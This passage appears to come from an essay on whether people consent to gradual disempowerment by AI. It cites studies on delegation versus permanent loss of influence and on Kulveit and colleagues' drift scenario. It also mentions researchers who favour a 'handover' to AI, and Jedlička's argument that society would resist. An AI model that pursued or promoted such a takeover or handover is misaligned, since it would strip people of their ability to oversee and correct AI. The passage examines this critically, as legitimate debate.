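Someone might say that people who drift into such a future have consented to it, because they agreed to every step when they bought the cheaper product, hired the better adviser and voted for the faster-growing economy. Handing over decisions is not wrong in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, notes that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority, and that this need not be a problem. But it can do harm, especially when people have not given informed consent or have no safeguards.

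*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation from permanent disempowerment. In ordinary delegation, people can still change the goals and the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Agreeing to a step you can undo is very different from agreeing to one you can't, which is also why exit and revival mattered for small groups. In a gradual process, people may not know which steps they can undo.

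The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe does badly on this test. Those who resist lose out to those who don't, and parts of cultural life may come to require AI, with no practical way to opt out. People in this position have consented to a series of bargains, much as Parsi couples consented to small families, but it would be a stretch to say that they have consented to the end of humanity. Teslo likewise cannot see where the consent of most of humanity comes into the "handover" that some AI researchers favour.

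In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would drift so passively. He argues that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They "depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people usually notice large changes, argue about them and organise. He expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict.

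If Jedlička is right, humanity is less likely to lose its influence without noticing. That should reassure anyone who fears succession, but it also makes a peaceful succession harder to achieve. People who want to go on having children would be among the most likely to organise against it, and a movement to replace humanity would have to win them over, wait for them to change their minds, or fight them.
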